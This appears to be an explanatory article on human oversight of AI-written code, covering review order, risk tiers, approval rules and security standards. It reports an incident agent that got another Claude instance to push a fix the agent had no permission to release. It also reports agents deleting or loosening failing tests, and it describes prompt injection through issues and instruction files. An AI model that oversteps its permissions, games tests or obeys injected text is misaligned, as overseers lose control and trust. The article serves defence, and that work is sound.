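# Human oversight of AI-assisted code: code review, test ownership and embedded security engineers

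## How a code change reaches users, and what changes when an AI writes it

Human oversight of AI-assisted code is the work people do to check, approve and answer for software that AI systems write, in whole or in part. Most of its methods are older than the AI. Developers were reading and testing one another's changes long before coding agents existed. These agents are AI systems that take a task in plain language, edit the files, run commands and test their own work. At a few companies they now write most of the new code, and engineers there spend more time directing and checking than typing. The old methods still apply, but they relied on some things that are true of human authors and not of agents. To show where the two differ, this section follows one change from the first request until a customer uses it.

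### One small change, from request to release

Suppose customers of an online shop want to download their invoices as PDF files. An employee writes this up as an issue, an entry in the team's list of known faults and wanted features, and a developer gives the issue to a coding agent.

The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores every file and its edit history. Each developer and agent works on a private copy, but the company builds its releases from one shared version, the main repository, so the agent's work in its own copy does not yet affect customers. There, the agent reads the files that deal with orders, adds a page with a download button, and picks a package (ready-made code by outside programmers) that can produce PDFs. It also runs the tests, which are small programs that each run part of the product and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test might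 create an order for two items at €10 each and check that the invoice comes to €20.

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to change the main repository that shows the added and removed lines for others to check. This triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds the code from scratch and runs the tests. A failed test normally blocks the change. Colleagues and AI reviewers read the lines and comment on them. The repository can also enforce approval rules, such as requiring a named person's consent. Once every condition is met, somebody merges the pull request into the main repository. Customers get their download button only after deployment, when the company installs the new version on the servers or devices where people use it.

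Anthropic described a longer version of this path in a post of 15 October 2026 about Claude Code, its coding agent. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* is a Japanese summary of the post. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent, without the first one's working context, reviews the changed lines. After it opens, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding, while a separate security review runs alongside. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier sorts changes by risk and determines how many people must approve each one. A queue then repeats the checks against the newest main version, because two changes that pass separately can still break the product together. Anthropic's employees get the new feature first, behind a switch that the team can turn off without a new release, and the public then gets it in two stages. If something still goes wrong,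 the team removes the change.

Human judgement enters this process in three places. In code review, a second person reads a change and decides whether to approve it before it is merged. This is meant to catch mistakes that a knowledgeable reader can see in the changed lines, such as a wrong condition, a forgotten case or an unrelated edit. Test ownership is responsibility for what a test requires, for keeping it working, and for deciding whether anyone may change or remove it. It guards against breakage, especially when a new feature damages an old one in a part of the product nobody was checking. Embedded security engineers are security specialists who work day to day inside a development team, with access to its code and discussions. Their job is to stop flaws that normal use would not expose and that a developer trying to finish a feature has little reason to look for.

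### How much of the code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure covers lines merged to production (the version that real users run) that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards the 80% as conservative because its attribution records have gaps and the remaining lines include files that other programs generate.

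Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" to the codebase in September 2026. This newer figure is hard to compare with the May one. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and the company does not disclose how much of Claude's code ships without human edits. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

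AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, with engineers approving it, according to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. By October, Pichai was calling the number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

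Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they have an interest in high figures. The latest figures from elsewhere are lower. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in the journal *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from US programmers on GitHub, the largest public host of code. Sonar, a vendor of code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage programmers, and their own estimates averaged 42% for 2025. But Sonar asked about code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", a broader definition than Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) concludes that the share across the industry remains unmeasured.

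Even a carefully measured share of AI-written lines leaves out most of what an overseer would like to know. If a team merges ten pull requests in a day, nine written by people at 20 lines each and one written by an agent at 1,820 lines, then AI wrote 91% of the lines and 10% of the pull requests. An overseer can't tell from either percentage who decided what to build or whether anyone read the 1,820 lines. Google's phrase about engineers' approval means that a person accepted the code, but not necessarily that they understood it.

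The volume of code doesn't measure progress either. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The multiple in the stock-market filing is 45, for the three months to September. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and concluded that its AI development was about twice as fast as a year before. The two comparisons start from different dates and count different things, but the gap between them is wide enough to be a good reason not to treat lines of code as a measure of work done.

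### What is different about an AI author

The most obvious difference when an AI writes code is the number of changes. Anthropic's shared repository received about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to company figures summarized by @IT. Volume is also rising on GitHub, which received roughly a billion commits (saved sets of edits) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, according to Anthropic.

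More code changes need not mean proportionally more breakage. In the Claude Code repository, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the proportion that the team had to revert fell by over 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 1.2 times as many pull requests. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports similar figures from Pichai. In the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest AI for coding work, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back a third fewer. Four weeks is a short period, and Mint cautions that the figures do not isolate the effect of the AI. Revert counts also include only the faults that somebody noticed.

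A colleague who wrote an invoice page can explain six months later why it leaves out cancelled orders. If an agent wrote the page, its working context is lost when the session ends unless the team saved a record. A developer can ask a new session of the same model, but it will reconstruct an answer from the current code, much as a stranger would, and may give a good reason for the omission even if it was an accident. *The Agentic SDLC* (Anderson, 2026), a paper for the insurer GEICO on security in software development, describes the same loss of security knowledge. Human engineers know which parts of a system may trust which others, but much of that knowledge is never recorded in the saved change, and an agent has only what somebody wrote down.

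Review used to spread understanding of the code through a team, because its members read each other's changes. Anthropic lists this as one of the two purposes of review, along with finding problems before release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company now claims nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase. Few people ever understood all of a large product, but it is more worrying when no one understands some part of it at all. In a remark the company published, one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

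The appearance of code is a less reliable guide to its quality than it used to be. Reviewers learn to read a change more closely when careless naming, missing comments or a muddled description suggests a tired or inexperienced author. An AI model produces neat code and a fluent summary whether or not the logic is right. Anthropic treats whether code works and whether another engineer can understand and build on it as separate questions. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code is now roughly as good as their own. Anderson relays a much bleaker result by Zhao and colleagues, in which 61% of AI-generated code worked but only 10.5% was secure. These figures are second-hand and predate current models, so they may have changed a good deal, but they show that working code can often be insecure.

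Finally, one AI system may write the code, the tests and the review. Suppose the shop's accountants want to subtract a €10 voucher after tax. A €100 order with 20% tax should then come to €110 (€120 less €10). The agent misunderstands and subtracts the voucher before tax, which gives €108 (€90 plus tax). If the agent also writes the test, the test will check for €108, and CI will pass. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns that tests from the agent that wrote the code give "no independent assurance". It also lists cruder failures, in which agents delete failing tests or loosen what a test requires until it passes.

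Companies that rely on AI reviewers try to restore some independence by separating the agents. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, explains that several agents review each pull request, each with a narrow task, and argues that they do not share biases and blind spots. Separate contexts do help, because a reviewer that never saw the writer's reasoning cannot inherit a mistake from it. The argument is less convincing when the agents run on the same model, since they would all share any misconception from training, and the €108 invoice could look right to each of them.

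An instruction is also not enough to keep the roles apart. Anthropic had an agent that investigated incidents and could propose fixes but had no permission to release them. After a model upgrade, it used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate caught it. Clinton concludes that an agent's access includes its access to other agents.

### Faults, vulnerabilities and planted changes

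What can go wrong with the invoice page falls into three kinds, and the checks do not work equally well on all of them.

The €108 total is an ordinary fault, meaning that the product accidentally does something its owners didn't intend. Ordinary use reveals such faults sooner or later, because a customer or an accountant sees a wrong number. A test can catch them earlier if someone who knows the right answer set the test's expected result.

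A page can work perfectly for every honest customer and still have a security vulnerability. Suppose the address of the invoice page ends in the invoice's number. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 will see someone else's name, address and purchases unless the code checks that the invoice belongs to that customer. The issue didn't mention that check, and a test of whether the right customer can download the right file will pass without it. Old packages can also introduce vulnerabilities. OWASP notes that AI models often suggest versions that were current when the model was trained but in which researchers have since found vulnerabilities. These are mostly known kinds of problem, which Clinton counts among the "more familiar" threats, now arriving in greater volume.

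An attacker who plants harmful code can shape it to pass checks. With a human author, the attacker had to deceive or bribe a person, or break into an account. A coding agent offers another route because it may follow instructions it finds in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. OWASP lists issues, pull request comments, error messages, web pages and package release notes among the places where an attacker can leave such instructions. If outsiders can write to the shop's issue list, one of them could add a hidden line to the invoice request telling the agent to send a copy of each invoice to another address. The developer who gives the agent the issue may never see that line. Many coding agents also read files of standing instructions at the start of every session. These files are a more valuable target because altering one influences all the code the agent writes afterwards.

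Attackers can also get in through packages. AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and attackers watch for the invented names and register malicious packages under them. Anderson observes that scanning for known bad packages does not help much here, because the list predates the package. Reviewers also have difficulty catching the problem, because the pull request shows little more than a line naming, for example, a PDF package, and the harmful code is elsewhere. OWASP advises treating packages less than 30 days old with suspicion and keeping an internal list of approved ones.

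Much of the defence against planted changes has to come before review, by limiting what the agent can read and reach. Anthropic's developers run their agents on remote machines that can contact only listed destinations, so an agent following an injected instruction has few places to send data. When a team finds a planted fault, it has to correct the line, as it would for an ordinary fault, and also work out what else the agent read and changed while the instruction was in its context.

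## Deciding who must approve which change

Even when an agent's access is limited, a development organisation needs approval rules to determine who accepts the agent's work. To set up these rules, a team sorts its code by risk, names owners for each part, sets the number and kind of approvals required, and configures the repository to block any change that lacks them.

### Sorting the code and naming its owners

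A risk tier groups code by how much harm a fault in it could do, and determines which checks a change must pass. To assign a tier, the team needs to know what the code can reach, how soon somebody would notice a fault, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Customers of an online shop notice a misplaced button within minutes, and the next release fixes it. If the shop charges 5,000 customers twice, it can refund them at some cost, but it can't take back a leaked address. The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since a one-character edit to the login code can let anybody in.

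Each part of the code then needs a code owner, the person or team whose approval the repository requires for changes to those files. On GitHub, a file in the repository lists folders and their owners. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of the secure software development framework from NIST, the US standards agency, includes the example of having the code owner approve all changes that others make. A team is usually a better owner than one person, because one person will go on holiday and eventually leave.

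For the online shop with the invoice page, the rules might look like this.

| Risk tier | Code in the shop | Who must approve | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal tool | A page that shows warehouse staff how many parcels left today | No person before the merge. Tests and an automated reviewer must pass the change, and people check a sample later | The page reaches no customer data, and staff would notice a wrong count |
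| 2. Ordinary product code | Search, product pages, the layout of an invoice | One code owner who did not request the change | Customers see most faults quickly, and the team can undo them |
| 3. Login and payments | Passwords, refunds, the check that an invoice belongs to the customer | One code owner and one security engineer, neither of whom requested the change | A fault can expose data or lose money without any visible sign |
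| 4. Build system and the rules themselves | CI settings, the lists of owners and tiers, the agents' standing instructions | Two people from a small named group, neither of whom requested the change. No agent may approve or merge | A change here can switch off the checks on everything else |

An automated reviewer is an AI system that reads a pull request and comments on it or approves it. Relying on one alone for the lowest tier makes sense only if the tool being changed is harmless. A page where support staff look up any customer's orders is an internal tool, but it can reveal every customer's purchases, so it belongs in the same tier as login and payments.

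The invoice feature falls into two tiers because its layout is ordinary product code and its ownership check is sensitive. When a pull request touches more than one tier, the strictest usually applies to the whole request. This gives developers a reason to keep sensitive lines in separate files, which also makes those lines easier to review.

The top tier is the easiest for teams to forget. If the shop treated its list of tiers as ordinary product code, a developer, or an agent following an injected instruction, could open a pull request that moves the login folder to the lowest tier and describe the change as tidying up. Once a busy colleague approved it, the next pull request could change the login code with no human approval.

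The tiers also affect where reviewers spend their time. Suppose the shop gets 100 pull requests a week: 40 for internal tools, 45 for ordinary product code, 12 for login and payments, and 3 for the build system and rules. The table requires 45 + 24 + 6 = 75 human approvals, while requiring two for every change would take 200. At 20 minutes per approval, the tiers require 25 hours of review instead of nearly 67. The 15 riskiest changes get 30 of the 75 approvals. The saving depends on the team having put the changes in the right tiers.

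### Making the repository enforce the rules

Repository hosts can refuse to merge a change until CI has passed and the right people have approved it, which is more reliable than a handbook rule that people may forget or skip when they're in a hurry. The team should also set the host to cancel an approval after any later edit to the change. This setting matters more with agents, because an agent may respond to a reviewer's small comment by rewriting 200 lines within a minute, and the earlier approval would otherwise cover all of them.

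SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification for protecting software against tampering, also requires reviewers to approve the final version at its highest level, including any edits made during review. Approval holds for only one context, so code that two people approved for an experimental repository needs a new review before it enters the shop's main one.

File paths can determine who must approve a change, but not whether the change follows the company's engineering standards. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, uses AI for some of the work of checking this. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes more than 60 standards, divided into domains such as security or a particular programming language. Each domain has an owner who gives final approval to new standards. Each requirement uses the word SHOULD or MUST, and an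 AI reviewer checks every proposed change against these requirements.

While a new standard's status is "approved", the AI reviewer only comments on violations. After a separate decision moves the standard to "enforced", the reviewer can withhold approval or block the merge when code breaches a MUST requirement. Since the system began earlier in 2026, the reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%. These are Cloudflare's own figures, and Reimann does not say how many flags were wrong. Cloudflare is moving requirements that a program can verify mechanically to ordinary code-checking tools, which report in milliseconds, while the AI takes a couple of minutes.

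InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards Into an AI-Enforced Control System* concludes that not every rule should block a merge. The trial period is also worth copying for approval rules. For a month, a team can log the merges a new tier rule would have stopped, then correct obvious mistakes before developers start looking for ways around the rule.

### The two-person rule when an agent writes the code

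Under the two-person rule, at least two people must agree to a change before it takes effect. A second reader may notice a mistake, and neither a dishonest developer nor somebody with a stolen password can alter the product alone. When people wrote the code, the author and the reviewer satisfied the rule. With an agent, there may be a developer who asked for the change, an agent that wrote it and a colleague who reads it, and the team has to decide which of them count toward the two.

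If the developer who asked for the voucher feature also approves the agent's pull request, the rule seems satisfied when the agent counts as the author, but one human has controlled the change from start to finish. How much this matters depends on what went wrong. The developer is a real check against an instruction that an outsider hid in the issue, because they had no part in planting it. They may also notice if the agent ignored the request. They are less likely to notice an error in the request itself, such as subtracting the voucher before tax. If the developer is dishonest, their approval is no check at all, because they can ask for a flaw and then approve it.

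The person who prompted the agent should count as the author when the repository counts approvals, and should still read the code as carefully as a reviewer would. The security-testing company atsec has a similar policy for its own staff. It makes the human author responsible for everything an AI service produces and does not accept the tool as an author. The policy appears in an interview published by the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the payment card industry's security rules.

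An automated reviewer can find mistakes, and a later section covers how reliably it does so. As the second party, it protects against one person acting alone only if that person cannot influence it. If the developer can edit the file that contains its instructions, or if text in the pull request can cause it to approve, the developer controls both parties. An automated reviewer also can't be held accountable for its decision afterwards. That may be acceptable for the shop's warehouse page, but not for refunds, however accurate the reviewer is, because the second approval is partly meant to ensure that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

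Approval rules work only if the repository can distinguish agents from people. Many developers run an agent under their own account, so its edits appear in the log as theirs. If the account can approve pull requests, the agent can too, and the log will record its approval as a human's. An agent needs its own identity so that the team can give it fewer permissions than its user has, see later what it did, and shut it off without locking out the person. According to Clinton, for example, Anthropic's incident-investigating agent had an account that could only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs.

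Giving the agent an account may also let developers approve changes they started. Repository hosts generally stop authors from approving their own pull requests, so the developer cannot approve the voucher change if their own account opened it. If the agent's account opened it, the host may count the developer's approval as independent. The remedy is to record who started the work on every agent's pull request, and to exclude that person when counting independent approvals.

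### What the standards require

Three widely used standards give different answers about who counts as independent, and a company may have to satisfy more than one of them.

SLSA has the strictest rules about who must approve a change. In version 1.2, SLSA (2025) introduced a source track, which has four levels for how an organisation manages changes to its code. The lower levels cover keeping a reliable history and enforcing the organisation's own rules. Level 4 requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, which is a line of development, such as the main one, that the organisation has placed under its rules. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

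So an automated reviewer cannot count as either of the two people. If an agent uploads the voucher change under its own identity, two people have to review it, and the developer who prompted it may be one of them. If the agent works through the developer's account, the developer is the uploader on record and only one colleague has to review the change. Both cases involve two people, but only the first requires the developer to approve the finished lines, which is another reason to give agents their own accounts.

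The specification also permits a perpetual exception for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which proposes package updates, or a bot that moves code between repositories. A trusted robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A general coding agent fits these conditions badly because it is designed to do what one person tells it. However, the wording covers the robot's code and not its prompts, so a company could argue that its agent qualifies.

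The draft from NIST leaves much more to the organisation. It distinguishes code review, in which "a person looks directly at the code", from code analysis, in which tools look for problems with or without a person's help. The organisation decides whether to use either or both. In another example, the draft recommends that developers review their own code to complement, not replace, review by "other people or tools". A company could therefore follow the draft and use an automated tool as the independent reviewer. The draft does recommend tracking all changes "with accountability to the individual account", but that accountability is lost when an agent works under a borrowed account. These are all examples of how to carry out a task, so a company can depart from them and still follow the framework.

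PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment card data, doesn't require human code review. Under requirement 6.2.3, as WithPCI reproduces it, review may be manual, automated or both. If a company reviews manually, someone other than the code's author, with knowledge of secure coding, must review each change, and management must approve it before release (WithPCI, *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*). Management here can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer.

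With a human author, that makes three people. The requirement does not mention AI authors, so the number for an agent's refund change depends on who counts as the originating author. If it is the developer who gave the instruction, the change still needs three people. If it is the agent, the developer can be the reviewer and two people are enough. The shop would be wise to write down which interpretation it uses before an assessor asks. These conditions do not apply to a company that relies wholly on automated review, but it must still look for vulnerabilities and correct them before release. The requirement's wording comes from version 4.0.1, which added and deleted no requirements, according to the PCI Security Standards Council.

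### Should the rule depend on the author or on the risk?

All three standards would allow a company to treat AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. Amazon's response to a series of outages in March 2026 became the best-known test of the idea, although the company denies adopting stricter treatment.

Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The rule followed four severe incidents on Amazon's retail website in a week, including a six-hour failure that prevented shoppers from checking out. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes". The newspaper had also seen an email about the outages from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president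 in charge of the site's infrastructure.

Amazon said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. A spokesperson told IT Brew the same (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*), and *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off. Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the briefing before the meeting. The claim that the sign-off rule exists therefore comes from one newspaper's reading of internal documents. Amazon explicitly denies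 it, and nobody outside the company can settle the question.

The evidence for a risk-based measure is better. Roytburg cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measure covers about 335 "Tier-1" systems, including ordering and payments. Amazon's denial concerned rules for engineers who use AI, so it's compatible with a stricter rule for certain systems, regardless of who writes the code.

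The one incident that Amazon does connect with AI would have been hard to cover with a rule based on authorship. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied, and a rule about AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had counted the advice as assistance and reported it. A rule for critical systems would have covered the change in any case. Amazon blames the extent of the damage on its own systems, which let one team's error spread further than it should have.

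Still, there is a case for authorship rules. The briefing listed among the causes "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", and extra caution is a normal reaction to a new tool. AI-written code can look competent when it isn't, and an inexperienced engineer may not be able to tell. A senior engineer who has to sign off may notice that a junior colleague cannot explain the change. A rule based only on which files changed does not provide that supervision.

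The practical objections are stronger. The repository can check file paths, but it cannot reliably detect who or what wrote a line, so an authorship rule depends on people declaring their use of AI. The extra delay gives them a reason not to. The rule also stops distinguishing between changes once most code is AI-written. For example, on a team of two senior engineers and eight others, each of the eight might merge ten pull requests a week, 80% of them AI-assisted. That makes 64 changes a week that need a senior signature, or 32 for each senior engineer. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes more than a quarter of a senior engineer's working week, and a new label on the invoice page takes as much of that time as a change to refunds.

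In open-source projects, where anybody may propose a change, authorship also matters because maintainers often don't know the contributor and cannot ask an employer to answer for the work. The council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI tools, over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, accepts AI-assisted changes but asks contributors to disclose the tool, according to its documentation as of early 2026. An AI may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. A person has to review the code, sign and take full responsibility. Neither project can detect undisclosed use with certainty, but the kernel's rule gives an honest contributor less reason to hide it.

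Anthropic bases its approval rules on risk, which is necessary if agents write most of its code. Clinton writes that some entire codebases have "strict human approval processes", and that the company reserves human review for regulated or critical code. For other code, an AI reviewer may approve a change. The company logs every such approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. Separate tests check invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data. These tests can trigger further manual review.

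New AI reviewers at Anthropic start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, posting comments for people to approve while the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. Without these attempts, the trial would test only how well a reviewer handles honest mistakes. Clinton does not disclose what proportion of changes falls in each tier or how large the sample is, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's code people read. As outside support, he cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. This suggests that limited automatic approval needn't cause more outages, but not that it caused the improvement.

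On balance, risk is a better basis than authorship for deciding how many approvals a change needs. Authorship still matters in deciding whose approvals count, because the person who prompted an agent is not an independent reviewer of its work.

### How approval rules fail

A reasonable exception to the approval rules can become unsafe as tools change. Suppose a shop lets a bot update packages without human approval, as SLSA's robot exception allows. A year later, a developer connects the bot to an AI model so that it can repair code that an update has broken. An exception meant for changing version numbers now lets an AI rewrite the payment code without review. The shop could have prevented this by limiting the bot to the files that list packages and giving the exception an end date. The NIST draft recommends periodically re-evaluating all approved exceptions to security requirements. Cloudflare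 gives each requirement a permanent identifier, partly so that it can keep track of exceptions as the standards change.

Bypass rights are a broader kind of exception. Administrators can often merge without approval, which is useful when the shop is down and the only other code owner is asleep. But they may get used to doing so, or an agent running under an administrator's account may inherit the right. A workable emergency rule lets one person merge, alerts the rest of the team at once and requires a second person to review the change on the next working day. Under SLSA, an organisation that switches off a control and merges a change must restart its claim to continuous protection from a later version, which makes the lapse harder to conceal.

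Owners leave, change teams or stop working on the code they own. If the only owner of the refund code has left, the repository may block every change to it until an administrator bypasses the rule. Or the host may ignore an owner who no longer has access and let the change through without an owner's approval. To avoid this, owners should be teams of at least two people, and a weekly job should compare the list of owners with the staff directory. The job should also flag owners who haven't changed or reviewed their code for months, since they can still approve changes but may no longer understand the code.

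Approval rules applied to one pull request at a time can fail when a change is split across several. Suppose the function that fetches an invoice checks that the customer owns it, and the function is in a shared folder that counts as ordinary product code. One pull request adds an option, off by default, to skip the check for a nightly accounting report. A week later, another turns the option on by default in a harmless-looking settings file. Each needs only one approval, possibly from different people, and after the second merge any customer can read anyone's invoices. Someone can do this maliciously, but an agent that divides a large task into small pieces can also do it by accident.

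Stricter rules for large pull requests would not help, and would encourage more splitting. The shop would do better to put the shared function in the same tier as the pages that depend on it, and to show reviewers all the pull requests that belong to one task. It also needs a test of the invariant that runs on the whole product after every merge, because that test would fail on the second change regardless of which folder the line was in or who had approved it.

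## Reading an AI-written change: what a human reviewer finds and misses

A test of an invariant protects only against faults that somebody anticipated. To catch the rest, the approval rules require a person to review the pull request, and the value of that person's approval depends on how they read the change. Reading down from the first changed line works badly with AI-written code, because each tidy line looks reasonable to a reviewer who has not yet decided what the change should do.

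### An order for the reading

The reviewer should read the request and list its requirements before reading the code or the agent's summary of it. For the shop's invoice page, the list might include a download button, a page that produces the PDF, and a rule that only the customer who placed the order can fetch it. The list takes a minute to write, but it is much harder to write accurately after reading the code, which can influence the reviewer's idea of what was requested.

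Many reviewers can't check whether a change does what was asked because nobody told them why it was made. Understanding that context is reviewers' main difficulty, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the history and future of code review. Teams that use agents can easily fix this by saving the developer's instructions with the pull request. A reviewer who can see that the accountants asked for the voucher to be deducted after tax might notice that the code deducts it before tax.

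The next question is whether the change should exist at all. The shop may already email every customer a PDF invoice, in which case a "send it again" link would be enough. An agent asked for an invoice page will normally build one, and the developer who asked may not have known about the email. People hesitate to reject three days of a colleague's work, but throwing away half an hour of an agent's work wastes much less effort than maintaining an unneeded page for years.

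A reviewer should check the list of changed files before reading any of the lines, to see what the change touches. A change that adds an invoice page, for example, should involve the page itself, a button, some tests and perhaps the list of packages. If it also touches the login code, the CI settings or the agents' standing instructions, or if it removes a test, the reviewer should get an explanation before reading further.

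Next, the reviewer looks for where untrusted input enters and follows each value to where the code uses it. These inputs include the invoice number in the page's address and the customer's company name, which is easier to overlook. Some PDF packages convert a web page into a document. If the code pastes the company name into that page unchanged, a customer who registers web code as their company name may be able to make the shop's server fetch an internal address. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier audit of web code from five AI assistants, in which the weaknesses clustered in input validation, authentication, session handling and the security settings that a site sends to the browser.

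The reviewer then goes back to the notes from the beginning to look for what is missing. They check whether any line enforces the rule about who can fetch an invoice, what happens to a cancelled order, and whether somebody can request 10,000 PDFs in a minute.

The reviewer reads the tests last and asks whether they would fail if the code were wrong. The reviewer can check by deleting the ownership check in a private copy and running the tests. If they all still pass, they won't catch a later agent removing the check by accident. It also helps to ask where each expected value came from, as with the €108 invoice.

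### Why a missing check is harder to see than a wrong one

Suppose the heart of the invoice page is these two lines:

```
invoice = find_invoice(number_from_address)
return make_pdf(invoice)
```

Both lines are correct, so a reviewer who examines each one for mistakes will find none, yet any customer can now read anyone's invoice. If the agent had written a check that compared the invoice with the wrong customer, the reviewer might have noticed that the line looked odd. To notice a missing check, the reviewer has to remember that one belongs between these two lines, and nothing in the pull request indicates that.

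A missing line isn't always a fault either, since the page is safe if `find_invoice` itself refuses to return other people's invoices. The reviewer can learn that only by opening a file that the pull request doesn't change. If most of the shop's pages rely on such a function, reviewers get used to seeing no check on the page, so the one page that calls a function without the check looks like all the others.

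Tests of normal use won't reveal the gap either. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites BaxBench, a set of tasks in which AI models write the server side of web applications. Roughly half of the programs that worked were still open to attack. Another study it cites ran 360 controlled trials with different models, agent software and instructions, and found that small changes to the instructions were the most effective remedy. This is a good reason to write "only the customer who placed the order may download it" into the issue, so that the agent can implement the requirement and the reviewer can check for it.

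Simple code can still be insecure, so reviewers cannot assume a change is safe because it is easy to read. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs by human developers with programs from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human code had more maintainability problems. Those models are now old, and the gap may have changed.

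These problems get worse as a change grows, especially if it has several purposes. Suppose an agent fixes a refund rule in 6 lines and also renames a variable in 400 others. A reviewer who spreads 20 minutes evenly over the 406 lines spends about three seconds on each, or 18 seconds on the refund rule. If the agent had opened two pull requests, the reviewer could have skimmed the renaming, which CI can largely check, and spent ten minutes on the refunds. Kamalı and colleagues list the complexity of a change and the reviewer's workload among the factors that affect review quality. SmartBear, a company that sells review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in the 2000s and advised against reading more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. SmartBear has a commercial interest in the subject, and large changes may differ from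 small ones in other ways, but the advice is easy to follow. The pull requests should still link to one another, as the two-step invoice leak showed.

### How often reviewers find security faults

The high error-detection figures for code review come from formal inspections, a very different practice from modern review. Michael Fagan of IBM described these inspections in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team through the code, with individual preparation, written checklists and a check of every correction. Kamalı and colleagues report that in some cases these inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. Votta later found that people made most of the discoveries while preparing alone, which weakened the case for the team meeting. Modern reviewers still read the code alone, but most of the other steps are gone.

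Fagan's figure also covers errors of every kind, and reviewers have done much worse in experiments limited to security faults. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more effective. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

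Larissa Braz and colleagues studied why reviewers miss vulnerabilities. In 2021 they showed 146 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, a change that failed to validate its input properly. Many who missed the fault at first found it once the researchers said that there was one, but 60 people still could not find it. So some reviewers lack the knowledge to spot a vulnerability, and others don't look for one. In the team's 2022 experiment, with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the change.

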